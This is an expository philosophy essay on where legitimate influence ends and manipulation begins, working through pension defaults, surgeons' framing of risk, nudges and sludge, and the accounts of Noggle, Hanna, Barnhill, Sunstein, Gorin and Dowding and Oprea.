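# Where legitimate influence on choice ends and manipulation begins: defaults, framing and persuasive AI

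## Influence, nudges, defaults and manipulation: what the terms mean

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, want or do something, and people ordinarily distinguish it from both honest argument and force. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first English record of the word in this sense to 1828, and philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Interest grew after the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 2000s that governments and employers should arrange people's options to help them choose better. Critics asked whether such arrangements manipulate the people they are meant to help. People now ask the same question about software that learns what influences its users.

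An employer enrols every new member of staff in a workplace pension, and contributions leave their pay from the first month unless they return a form to opt out. A surgeon describing an operation that nine patients in ten survive can tell her patient that "90% survive" or that "10% die". Both statements are true and express the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients more often choose the operation when they hear the survival figure (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Neither the employer nor the surgeon lies or threatens anyone, and every option stays open, but both can predict which way their decision will push people. In each case, the influencer is the person or body that exerts the influence, and the target is the person whose choice it is meant to affect.

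### Persuasion, coercion and the ground between

Rational persuasion is influence through reasons that the target can weigh. The employer persuades rationally if it gives a new employee correct figures for what she and the firm would each pay into the pension, and lets her decide whether it is right for her.

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), most philosophers who have written on the subject since the 1960s follow Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which one agent uses threats to put pressure on another's will. An employer that dismissed anyone who left its pension scheme would be coercing its staff. Coercion also invalidates consent, so a patient's signature that a surgeon extracted by a threat would not authorise the operation.

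Persuasion supplies reasons, and coercion uses force or threats. Manipulation, as a working definition, is influence that instead interferes with how the target reaches a decision. For example, a manager manipulates a wavering recruit if he tells her that her colleagues will think her irresponsible for opting out, when he knows that they will not care. Some influence fits none of these three categories. A candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview gives the panel no argument about her abilities and makes no threat, but hardly anyone would say that she manipulated them.

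People also use "manipulation" for changing someone's situation rather than their mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a case that the philosopher Joel Rudinow devised in 1978. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. He climbs a water tower, and the police who talk him down bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. Smith has changed what the police believe, but the officer knows exactly what is going on and no longer has a workable way to refuse. Noggle calls what Smith does to the police psychological manipulation and what he does to the officer situational manipulation. A pension default or a surgeon's wording also changes the target's surroundings, but it doesn't remove any of her options. If it manipulates her, it must do so through the way she decides, so the psychological sense is the one that matters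 for nudges.

### The vocabulary of choice design

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, such as the order of dishes along a cafeteria counter. Sunstein said in a McKinsey interview, *Much anew about ‘nudging’*, that any situation in which a person chooses has some architecture. A nudge is a change in that architecture that predictably shifts choices without removing options or making them much costlier. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning crisps is not, because it removes an option.

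Thaler and Sunstein have a separate word, "sludge", for friction that stops people from doing what they set out to do. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that sells subscriptions with one click but makes readers telephone during limited hours to cancel. The employer's pension default remains a nudge if the opt-out form takes two minutes, but a form that takes an afternoon and three signatures starts to make leaving difficult.

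A default rule sets the option a person gets by doing nothing. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension. In the early days of 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer, many workers never joined, even where the employer would have added generous contributions, because joining required a series of decisions described in financial language. Automatic enrolment uses the same inertia to keep workers in the plan. A default can also be meant to benefit people other than those it applies to. Sunstein mentions automatic enrolment in clean-energy programmes in Switzerland, which aims to cut greenhouse-gas emissions and lets customers opt out.

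Active choice removes the default and requires the person to pick an option to proceed. The employer could require recruits to tick either "join" or "do not join" before they can submit the joining form. A frame is one of several wordings of the same facts, such as either of the surgeon's two sentences.

Some defenders of nudges argue that because choice architecture is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately is not manipulative. The surgeon has to use some wording, and even if she gives both figures, one must come first, so they see nothing manipulative in picking the order on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones, riding a crowded subway car to a job interview, is bound to bump into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse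 this bump. The defenders are still right that the surgeon cannot be faulted merely for influencing the patient, since she could not have avoided it. A complaint has to concern how or why she influenced him.

### Three families of account

Philosophers have tried to say what manipulation consists in, and most of their accounts fall into three rough families.

The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people commonly imagine, with a flashed "Drink Coke" sending cinemagoers to the counter before they had thought about it, but it almost certainly doesn't. The threshold for bypassing is hard to set. If an influence counts only when it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, the definition covers brainwashing, hypnosis as films portray it, and very little else. It excludes guilt trips,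 because the target does deliberate, though with undeserved guilt weighing on one side. It also excludes the case of the surgeon's patient, who may think harder about the operation than about anything else that year.

If instead any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, the definition of manipulation covers smiling at a clerk, showing a graphic picture of what smoking does, and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end. Cohen adds that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark depending on how the speaker delivers it, and nobody assesses the delivery as an argument. If such things bypass reason in the relevant sense, all of language is manipulation. Some emotional appeals could be counted as rational, but deciding which ones is nearly the question the account was supposed to answer. A more promising approach is to drop the word "bypass"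 and ask whether the influence makes the target's deliberation worse.

Accounts in the second family start from trickery. Their model is Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy. Most of these accounts cover more than outright lies, because true statements can also trick people. Cohen describes someone who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier and asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". The statement is true but gives no real reason, yet Cohen reports research in which it worked as well as a real one. The target mistakes a bad reason for a good one. Similarly, the surgeon's frame might leave the patient with more confidence, or more fear, than a one-in-ten risk of death warrants, though she has told him nothing false. Trickery accounts have trouble with open tactics such as nagging, which most people would still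 call manipulation. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes both the aim and the method plain, and the parent who gives in may have no mistaken belief or misplaced emotion.

The third family of accounts treats manipulation as pressure, which fits nagging well. In a textbook case from medical ethics, a physician makes clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees for the sake of the relationship. He could have refused, so the physician did not coerce him. Cohen objects to ranking influence by pressure, with rational persuasion exerting none, coercion the most, and manipulation somewhere in between. Suppose a gang member in an alley demands your shoes and threatens to beat you up, while in another encounter a frivolous rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. You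 may find the offer harder to resist than the threat. Yet the threat is coercive and the offer is at most manipulative, so the amount of pressure cannot be what separates the two. The pressure account also explains little about the cases of the employer and the surgeon, since an opt-out form and a survival figure put hardly any pressure on anyone. This is less damaging than it looks, because most writers in this family claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others.

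Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Several philosophers, including Cohen, doubt that any definition will work. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, leave that question open but hold that there are core cases surrounded by grey areas. They borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can state the exact conditions for being one. This gives someone judging a real case reason to ask which troubling features the influence has instead of searching for a definition.

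### Classifying and condemning

Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong all things considered. Few philosophers merge the two by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, and Jongepier and Klenk set out an argument by Allen Wood against doing so. If someone asks what is morally problematic about social media, the answer that it can be manipulative is informative only if "manipulative" describes something other than the wrongness it is supposed to explain. Wood also gives the example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security remove the heckler by force. We might well applaud the politician, even though "manipulation" is the right word for what he did.

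The opposite mistake is to define manipulation as every influence except persuasion and coercion, and to hold that manipulation is always wrong. Rational argument would then be the only permissible influence, apart from any justified coercion, and few people would accept that.

How heavily manipulation counts against an act is disputed. On one view manipulation is pro tanto wrong, so it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. On another it is prima facie wrong, so it is presumed wrong, but no objection remains once something defeats that presumption. Both views can permit an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But if an honest method would work equally well, only the pro tanto view gives him a moral reason to prefer it. Perhaps the most plausible view combines the two. The presumption is defeated for a feint in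 a football match or a play that works on its audience's emotions, but in other cases it stands and can only be outweighed. Cohen rejects even the presumption, arguing that a great deal of manipulation merely eases social life.

Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is justified. Automatic enrolment in the pension could be manipulative even if it leaves staff better off, because people can be manipulated for their own good. The benefit bears on whether the influence is justified. Nor would showing that enrolment is not manipulative be enough to make it acceptable. Cohen gives the example of a grumpy pedestrian who knows the way to the market but tells a stranger "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. In Cohen's view, the pedestrian has lied without manipulating anyone, and the stranger still has a complaint.

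### Who judges, and in what order

The designer is usually the first person who has to judge whether an influence is manipulative. This might be a benefits manager drafting an enrolment letter, a surgeon about to speak to a patient, or an app developer. Designers know their own reasons better than anyone else does and can still change the design. Knowing their own reasons helps less with software, because an algorithm that tests notifications and keeps the ones that hold users longest may settle on tactics that nobody chose. A regulator judges from outside and needs a standard that applies across many firms. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose if it identifies the forms that government should regulate. An ethics reviewer, such as a member of a hospital committee, has to decide whether consent is valid.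 Medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

All of them can put the same three tests to a case, in this order:

1. Does the influence leave the target worse placed to deliberate? This concerns what she knows and notices, how much time and pressure there is, and how easily she can revise the choice. It comes first because a judge can often answer it without knowing anyone's motives. For the pension, it directs attention to the letter and the opt-out form.
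2. Are the influencer's reasons honest? The surgeon who says "90% survive" to calm a terrified patient and the surgeon who says it to fill her operating list use the same words.
3. Could the target see the influence? A recruit who reads that she will be enrolled unless she objects can notice the default and act on it. A patient who hears only one of the two figures may never realise that there was another way to put it.

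## Testing whether the person is left worse placed to deliberate

The first test is whether an influence makes the target's deliberation worse, which can happen even if she then thinks hard about her choice. The philosopher Jason Hanna based a definition on this idea in a 2015 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that manipulation (or at least some types of it) "involves the intentional use of nonrational means of influence", and that those means must "affect the target's deliberation for the worse".

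A leaflet with a misprinted death rate can worsen a patient's deliberation, but it does not meet Hanna's definition, because nobody meant the error to influence the patient. A graphic photograph of a smoker's lung is a deliberate, nonrational influence, but it meets the definition only if it makes people reason less well about smoking. It may do the opposite by getting them to take seriously a danger they already knew about. Requiring that deliberation get worse therefore deals with many of the cases that caused trouble for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason.

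Hanna applied the idea to nudges in his 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, which defends paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Andrew I. Cohen (not the Cohen of *An Elusive Concept*) reports in a review that Hanna discusses eye-catching nutrition labels, cafeterias that favour healthy dishes, and insurance and pension plans with a prudent default. Hanna holds that none of these is necessarily manipulative, because each can help people act on their best reasons.

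### Four versions of the condition

Noggle had proposed a related condition in 1996. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Barnhill describes these ideals in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. A person should attend to all and only the beliefs that are true and relevant. Her desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do, and her emotions should make the most important features of the situation stand out. Noggle pictures the manipulator as adjusting the target's psychological levers away from their proper settings.

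This condition is more specific than Hanna's about what can go wrong. The surgeon's patient may hold no false beliefs and still attend too much to survival and too little to death. Noggle's condition also makes the direction of an influence matter more than its method. If you describe starving children in vivid detail so that a friend gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you are appealing to his feelings, but you are moving him towards the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and does not count it as manipulation.

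The ideals in Noggle's condition are the ones the influencer believes in. If a surgeon frightens her patient because she sincerely but wrongly believes that his illness is deadly if untreated, she does not manipulate him on Noggle's view, even if she is to blame for her mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Hanna among those who instead ask whether the mental state or reason that the influencer introduces is in fact faulty. By that standard the patient's fear is faulty, because the danger is not real. The two standards also give different results for a surgeon who sets out to exaggerate a danger but, through ignorance, describes it accurately. She has tried to manipulate her patient, but the facts warrant the fear he ends up with.

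Hanna's objective standard suits this first test better, since a judge can apply it without knowing what the surgeon believed. It also avoids an objection in *Interpersonal Manipulation* to accounts on which the manipulator aims to make someone fall short of norms of belief or feeling. According to that paper, the falling short is only a side effect. A salesman who exaggerates wants the sale, and would have told the truth if it had sold as well. Hanna's wording requires only that the influencer chose the means and that the means had a bad effect.

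Noggle's 2025 book offers a broader condition, the "Mistake Account", which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be adopting a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or it can be acting against one's own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Noggle uses the second kind to account for nagging. A parent who gives in and buys her child a phone may still believe, correctly, that the child should not have one, and her mistake is failing to act on that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and the doubt seems fair. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have judged, quite sensibly, that a quiet evening was reason enough to buy it.

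Barnhill thinks Noggle's original condition was nearly right but too broad, and she narrows it case by case. The influence must succeed, because a failed attempt doesn't manipulate anyone. It must also act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions, which rules out the case of a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her agreeable. Barnhill also excludes lying and intimidation, and concedes that readers may find these exclusions ad hoc.

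Barnhill's main amendment concerns self-interest. In one of her fictional cases, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions which look tough will help him get re-elected, and this moves Bush to invade Iraq. Rove knows that nobody should weigh his own career so heavily when deciding on a war, so he has knowingly made Bush fall short of an ideal. Yet in Barnhill's view, Rove has only given information and advice. She compares this with a father who dislikes the cost of his daughter's holiday in Brazil. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Both Bush and the daughter fall short of an ideal, he by feeling too little guilt and she by feeling too much, but only the daughter seems to have been manipulated.

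Under Barnhill's final condition, a manipulated person must fall short "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely to be against her interest in the particular context. Barnhill rejects the view that manipulation must make people act against their own interests, because of a case in which a nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes medicine he needs. The patient benefits, but she still thinks the nurse manipulates him. The case fits her condition because letting a flirtation decide whether to take heart medicine usually serves people badly.

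The draft that contains these cases refers to the manipulator's own ideals and requires intention. The definition in the published 2014 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, mentions neither, and Barnhill suggests there that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts.

The self-interest clause may well capture how people use the word "manipulation", but it gives odd results for nudges. Under the clause, a clean-energy default that relies on customers' inertia and costs them slightly more may count as manipulation if inertia is a poor way to choose a tariff. A leaflet that talks the same customers into worrying too much about their own bills does not count, though it may distort their thinking just as much. Someone who wants to know how well placed the target is to deliberate can leave the clause out, since Bush thinks badly about the war after Rove's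 advice whether or not the advice counts as manipulation.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, argues that a statement or action is manipulative when it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. Hanna, Noggle and Barnhill all require some decline or shortfall in the target. Sunstein instead sets a minimum that the influence itself must meet, so anyone applying his test need not work out how the target would otherwise have deliberated. They do have to decide how much engagement is enough, which varies with what is at stake. Asking someone on a date in a flirtatious way engages very little deliberation, and Barnhill rightly says that it need not be manipulative, but the same manner would be out of place in a talk about surgery.

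Sunstein's and Hanna's conditions can lead to different verdicts on the surgeon's frame. A patient who hears "90% survive" and then deliberates for a week has clearly used her capacity for reflective choice, so Sunstein's condition may permit the wording. Hanna's condition may still rule it out if she gives too little thought that week to the chance of dying. The word "sufficiently" lets a regulator set the threshold case by case, which suits Sunstein's 2025 book because it aims only for an approximate definition for use in law. It is less helpful to a surgeon who wants to know beforehand which words to use.

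### Listing the components

A target's deliberative position is how well placed she is to weigh a choice. Dividing it into components makes "for the worse" something that a judge can check. For the recruit whom her employer enrols in a pension unless she objects, the questions would be these:

- What does she know? She needs to know what she will pay, what the firm adds, and that she may leave the scheme. A false belief about any of these counts against the arrangement.
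- What does she notice? The letter may state her right to opt out and place it where few people look, or surround the contribution rate with so much reassurance that she never thinks about her rent.
- How much time and pressure is there? A deadline on her first day leaves less room for thought than one a month later. A manager who stands over her while she signs adds pressure even if he keeps silent.
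- How easily can she revise the choice? If she can leave next month and get her money back, a hasty decision costs her little. If the scheme locks the money in, she has to think it through now.

Noggle's ideals mostly concern knowledge and attention, and his later point about akrasia concerns pressure. Guilt and fear are relevant because they affect attention and pressure, as they did for the daughter who cancelled her holiday. None of the four conditions covers revision, but it should be added, because a person who can reverse a decision can deliberate again after the influence has worn off, knowing how the choice turned out.

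The components can move in opposite directions. In one of Barnhill's cases, based on the political theorist Robert Goodin, a member of Congress gives a speech full of acronyms and obscure programmes, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the bill will wreck the economy. The listeners have received a lot of information, but they are so desperate to make sense of it that they accept the speaker's interpretation. An employer could do the same by giving staff a forty-page pension guide with a cheerful one-line summary.

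No formula adds the components together, so the judge has to work out which of them the choice depends on. For the members of Congress, it is attention. They cannot use the extra information if they cannot sort it, so it does not make up for the confusion.

### Choosing a baseline

Hanna's definition does not specify what "for the worse" is compared with. Framing shows that the baseline cannot simply be what the target would have chosen without the influence, because there may be no such choice. *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (Hanna 2011) starts from the fact that equally informative descriptions of the same options lead people to make different choices. If a patient would consent to an operation when told that "90% survive" but refuse when told that "10% die", she had no single choice before anyone described the operation. Philosophers disagree about how this affects her consent,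 and *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that it does not invalidate it. A judge can still apply the present test by comparing how well placed she is to choose, even where she has no settled choice.

Suppose the patient arrives knowing only that the operation is serious. The surgeon tells her "90% survive" and says nothing more about the risk. The wording does not change how long she has to decide or her freedom to withdraw, so the judge only has to compare what she knows and notices with a baseline. The result depends on which baseline the judge uses.

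| Baseline | The patient's position at that baseline | Position after "90% survive" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influence | She knows that the operation is serious but has no figure to go with her worry | Better |
| The likeliest alternative, here a colleague who would have said "10% die" | She knows the same fact, and her attention goes to death | About the same |
| What the surgeon owes her, here both figures and an invitation to compare them | She knows the same fact and notices both sides of it | Worse |

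The words, the patient and the operation are the same in every row. Two people who disagree about whether the surgeon manipulated her patient may therefore agree on all the facts but have different baselines in mind.

Comparing the patient with herself before the appointment is simple, but nearly all influence passes this test because almost any true statement leaves a person knowing more than she did. If the surgeon quoted the survival rate and withheld a high rate of paralysis, the patient would still leave knowing more than when she arrived. This baseline is most useful for detecting influence that takes away something the person already had, as when a salesman hurries a customer who was thinking carefully, or a relative makes someone doubt an accurate memory.

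Comparing what the surgeon said with the most likely alternative gives a better idea of the difference the surgeon made. It is also the comparison an experiment can measure, by showing different versions to different groups. But the verdict then depends on local habits. Saying "90% survive" leaves the patient worse placed if the colleague on duty would have given both figures, but better placed if he would have given none, so a change in the staff rota could reverse the verdict. In a trade where misleading forms are normal, every firm could defend its own form by pointing to its competitors.

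Some people will also object that this baseline ignores whether the influence is intentional. A passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* describes students whose cafeteria choices depend on where the dishes stand, however they are displayed. A manager who arranges the dishes deliberately may leave these students no worse at choosing than they would have been. According to the passage, there is still an important difference between a choice that someone has intentionally shaped and one that nobody has. The difference is real, but it lies in what the manager is doing rather than in how well the students deliberate, so it matters for the second test, which examines the manager's reasons.

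A baseline set by what the influencer owes the person explains why people expect more of some influencers than of others. A surgeon seeking consent owes her patient a fair picture of the risk, while a rival bidder at an auction doesn't have to tell anyone what the painting is worth. The drawback is that anyone judging a case needs a view about duties before making the comparison, so people who disagree about what doctors must disclose will also disagree about whether the surgeon's framing was manipulative.

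Even if "worse placed" means "worse placed than she had a right to be", calling the frame manipulative does more than repeat the accusation that it is wrongful. The duty to give both figures doesn't depend on whether the frame is manipulative, because it applies to a surgeon who forgets the second figure as much as to one who leaves it out on purpose. Wood's objection to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it, applies to definitions that build in wrongness completely, as "wrongful homicide" does for murder. A definition may still connect manipulation with something we have independent grounds to object to.

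The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. On her view, if the surgeon's framing is wrong, the wrong might simply be a failure to disclose. Her account needs an independent right behind every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and it is not obvious which right the father infringes when he makes his daughter feel guilty about Brazil.

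A judge should state which baseline the verdict uses, and try the less contested comparisons before relying on duties. If the target is worse placed than she was before and than she would have been under the likeliest alternative, the influence has harmed her deliberation, whatever the influencer had a duty to disclose. If she is worse placed only compared with what the influencer owed her, the dispute is about that duty, and the parties should argue about it openly. For surgeons, employers and others whose role gives them such duties, this last comparison should decide the matter, because common practice in a hospital or an industry doesn't determine how much its patients or customers are entitled to understand.

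### Influence that offsets a bias

People seldom start from a neutral position. Suppose the patient's uncle died under anaesthetic, and any mention of risk now fills her with dread. When she hears "10% die", she reacts as if the chance were 40%. If the surgeon instead says "90% survive", and this halves the risk she feels, she reacts as if the chance were 20%. She is still too frightened, but the risk she feels is now 10 percentage points above the true risk rather than 30. The surgeon has deliberately used a nonrational means and left the patient better placed to deliberate.

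Such an influence meets Hanna's condition. It also meets Noggle's, provided the surgeon is sincerely trying to bring her patient's fear into line with the risk. Noggle similarly regards it as therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to instil desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what he has reason to do. The same reasoning supports Hanna's view of pension defaults. If inertia would keep a recruit out of a scheme that she has every reason to join, a default that uses inertia to keep her in can bring her closer to acting on those reasons.

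The argument depends on the patient having the bias. Another patient might be careless about danger and hear "10% die" as if it were 5%. If "90% survive" halves his sense of the risk too, he reacts as if it were 2.5%, and his error grows from 5 percentage points to 7.5. A surgeon who knows both patients can speak to each differently, but an employer or health department that sends one letter to thousands of people knows at best their average bias. The letter may leave recipients better placed on average but some of them worse placed, so anyone judging it should ask who those people are and how much they stand to lose.

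It also matters whether the influencer had a better way to correct the bias. Some defenders of nudging argue that a nudge cannot undermine rational capacities that were already failing. The frightened patient is a poor example for their argument, because the surgeon could give both figures, ask what worries her, and explain how her case differs from her uncle's. That would reduce her fear and help her know and notice more. Giving only the reassuring figure may therefore still fall short of what the surgeon owes her. The argument is more convincing when conversation is impossible, or when people have heard the full explanation many times and still do not act on it.

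Anyone who tries to correct a bias also has to decide what counts as one, and may mistake disagreement for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of *Phishing for Phools*, a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller about manipulative selling. Skwire thinks they infer manipulation from choices they find irrational, and so show contempt for people poorer than themselves. The same mistake is easy to make with a nudge. A recruit who opts out of a pension to pay off an expensive debt may have no bias for the employer to correct.

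A related difficulty, which the encyclopedia points out, is that accounts of this kind have to specify which reasons manipulation interferes with, since a person's reasons may be prudential or moral, and may depend on the facts or on what she believes. A patient of eighty may care more about spending the summer at home than about living longer. If a surgeon thinks she undervalues survival and pushes her towards the operation, he corrects a bias by his standards but creates one by hers. If the influence is supposed to help her, the standard should be her own settled aims, corrected for factual mistakes.

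Andrew Cohen objects to Hanna on different grounds, arguing that a reasonable person may prefer the freedom to fail. He grants that if all that matters is that people comply with the best reasons, then Hanna is right and nothing is distinctively objectionable about paternalism. But some smokers, for example, would rather live in a world where they can smoke and bear the consequences than in one where others protect them from smoking. Someone with this preference can object to a nudge that corrects her bias even if she admits that it works.

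This is a serious complaint about paternalism, and a policy-maker has to answer it when justifying the nudge. But it does not show that the nudge left her worse placed to deliberate, or that the nudge was free of manipulation. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, warns that a designer can rely on people who reason well to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. The test of the influencer's reasons covers that concern.

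### Subliminal messages that improve a choice

If offsetting a bias can excuse a frame or a default, it may seem to excuse far too much. Suppose subliminal messages worked as people imagine, and a television channel flashed "Save for retirement" too briefly for anyone to notice. A viewer who has always meant to save but kept putting it off starts saving. The influence is deliberate and nonrational, but it has brought her conduct closer to her own reasons. It seems acceptable under Hanna's condition, and under Noggle's it would count as a kind of counselling. Yet many people would call it manipulation as readily as if the message had told her to buy Coke. It is also manipulation under Sunstein's formula, because a message she cannot perceive does nothing to engage her capacity for reflective choice.

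Hanna's defenders could accept the result and say that the channel wrongs the viewer without manipulating her, perhaps by violating a right against interference with her mind. This is consistent, and the grumpy pedestrian who lied about the way to the market shows that an influence can be wrong without being manipulative. But people would then have to give up a firm judgement about a clear case to keep a definition. The classification would also depend entirely on the content of the message, although the method is what disturbs most people.

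Another reply separates the choice from the deliberation behind it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator may get someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. On this view, the viewer saves because of a flash on a screen and not because she has thought about old age, so her deliberation has suffered even though her choice has improved. This reply creates a difficulty for Hanna, who wants to say that a cafeteria need not manipulate a diner by placing apples at eye level. A diner who takes an apple because of where it is placed does not choose it for her health either. The reply also fails if we imagine a more sophisticated message that makes the viewer care about old age exactly as much as she should.

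A better defence goes back to the components of the viewer's position. They suggest why hypothetical subliminal adverts for brushing one's teeth could, as the passage that Collins quotes claims, threaten people's ability to choose well more than the foibles that make them neglect their teeth. The viewer can learn from experience that she puts off saving and arrange a monthly transfer to compensate, but she can't plan around a message she doesn't know about. The diner, by contrast, can see where the fruit is and reach past it. If the viewer sets up the transfer while the channel is still pushing her to save, she may put away money she needs for rent, and she will look for the cause in the wrong place. Although her first choice was a good one, she is worse placed to notice what moves her and to revise what she does.

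This defence works against a message that the channel repeats, or one that the viewer might have made unnecessary by dealing with the habit herself. It fails against a single message that corrects, once and by exactly the right amount, a bias she would never have discovered. She has as much knowledge and time as before, and she had no plan for the message to upset. If she is worse placed at all, it is only because she could not detect what moved her, and counting that as a worsening brings the question of visibility into the first test. It is clearer to admit that the influence passes this test and may still be manipulative. The influencer still has to explain why he chose a method that she could not see.

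## Testing the influencer's reasons and honesty

Some influences seem manipulative even though they leave the target as able to deliberate well as before. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a man called Jacques who believes in God and is convinced, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit money when Jacques dies, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, intending that he will accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, finds them convincing and takes his own life.

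James does not rush Jacques or play on any bias, and if the arguments are sound, Jacques understands his situation better than before. Jacques's choice is irreversible, but James did nothing to make it so. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another while offering only good reasons or sound arguments.

A defender of target-centred tests could reply that Jacques reasons badly after all. Perhaps he should never have believed that a godless life is meaningless, or should not have let a metaphysical argument decide whether he lived. Gorin considers a view of this kind, on which James has given Jacques a reason that explains his suicide but does not justify it. This reply is less helpful for a case in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters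 have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, so if she has manipulated them, the explanation must lie in her own reasons.

In a more everyday case from Parmer, a grocer puts high-margin snacks by the entrance and low-margin snacks by the tills. For small purchases, many customers sensibly take the first thing that is good enough, so they take a snack from the entrance. They have more reason to choose the snacks by the tills, which cost about the same and are tastier or healthier. The grocer relies on his customers to judge for themselves whether a snack is good enough and to see no reason to look further. In Parmer's terms, he leaves their self-guidance intact and exploits it for his own ends.

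Parmer thinks the grocer undermines some part of the customers' autonomy other than the authenticity of their desires, by using his knowledge of psychology to exert substantial control over them. He points out that the more wholeheartedly customers want the snack, the less likely they are to stop and look elsewhere, so the grocer's plan works best on people whose motives are authentic.

If the grocer swapped the two displays, his customers would be no better at choosing. They would follow the same rule, with the same time and freedom to walk on, and go home with better snacks. But they might choose differently if they knew why he arranged the snacks as he did. As Parmer notes, a shopper who suspects that whoever arranged the shelves did not have her interests in mind may decide that coming first is no reason to take a snack. By keeping his reasons to himself, the grocer withholds information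 she could use.

### Suitable Reasons and Testimonial Honesty

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, hold that an influence is free of manipulation if and only if it meets two conditions.

- Suitable Reasons: the reasons that the influencer offers for a claim are also, in the influencer's own opinion, reasons to accept it, even if he or she has other reasons not to. Where the aim is to get the target to choose something, the claim must in turn be a reason for choosing it over the alternative.
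- Testimonial Honesty: the influencer intends to give the target relevant and truthful information, and not to hide information that bears on his or her intentions.

They adapted these conditions from Keith Dowding's earlier account of persuasion, in which both parties try to learn the truth together. That standard suits a seminar but is too demanding for a government letter, and the new conditions are weaker. A woman may urge a friend to get vaccinated because none of her own vaccinated friends has caught COVID-19. The argument is poor, but if she believes it, she is persuading her friend and not manipulating him. She need not act on the reason herself, since she may have a medical condition that rules out the vaccine. Persuaders may also have something to gain, as when a brewer who thinks her beer is the best in town says so in order to sell it.

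James fails Suitable Reasons because he doesn't regard God's non-existence as a reason for suicide, though he does regard his arguments as reasons to deny that God exists. Dowding and Oprea use the case to show that this condition can fail while Testimonial Honesty holds, because James believes what he tells Jacques. That seems too generous to James, because he also conceals the inheritance, which bears directly on his intentions. The example works better if James admits that he hopes to inherit. He would then be open about his aim and say only what he believes, but he would still be relying on Jacques to treat God's non-existence as a reason for suicide, which James thinks it isn't.

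Testimonial Honesty is the only condition that fails when a seller claims that his junk food is nutritious, knowing that it isn't. He and his customers would both consider good nutrition a reason to buy the food, so Suitable Reasons holds. True statements can also fail Testimonial Honesty. Dowding and Oprea complain about newspapers that report how much an activity raises the risk of heart disease without giving the baseline risk. A doubled risk sounds alarming until the reader learns that it has gone from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Whether such a report is manipulative depends on whether the writer left the baseline out on purpose. Dowding and Oprea suggest that influencers decide what is relevant by asking what they would want to know if they had to make the decision themselves.

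Gorin's example of Dr Rasmussin shows that someone can violate Testimonial Honesty while saying only true things. His patient Ms Jackson is ninety, has perhaps six months to live, and demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. He thinks the treatment would be futile and would deprive a younger or healthier patient, and he does not intend to provide it. To spare her feelings, he doesn't tell her this. Instead he says that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, knowing that hearing that 90% survive would not have put her off, and she "refuses" it. The doctor may well regard a 10% death rate as one reason against the treatment, and Suitable Reasons does not require it to be his main one. But he has hidden both his real reason and the fact that she had no choice to make.

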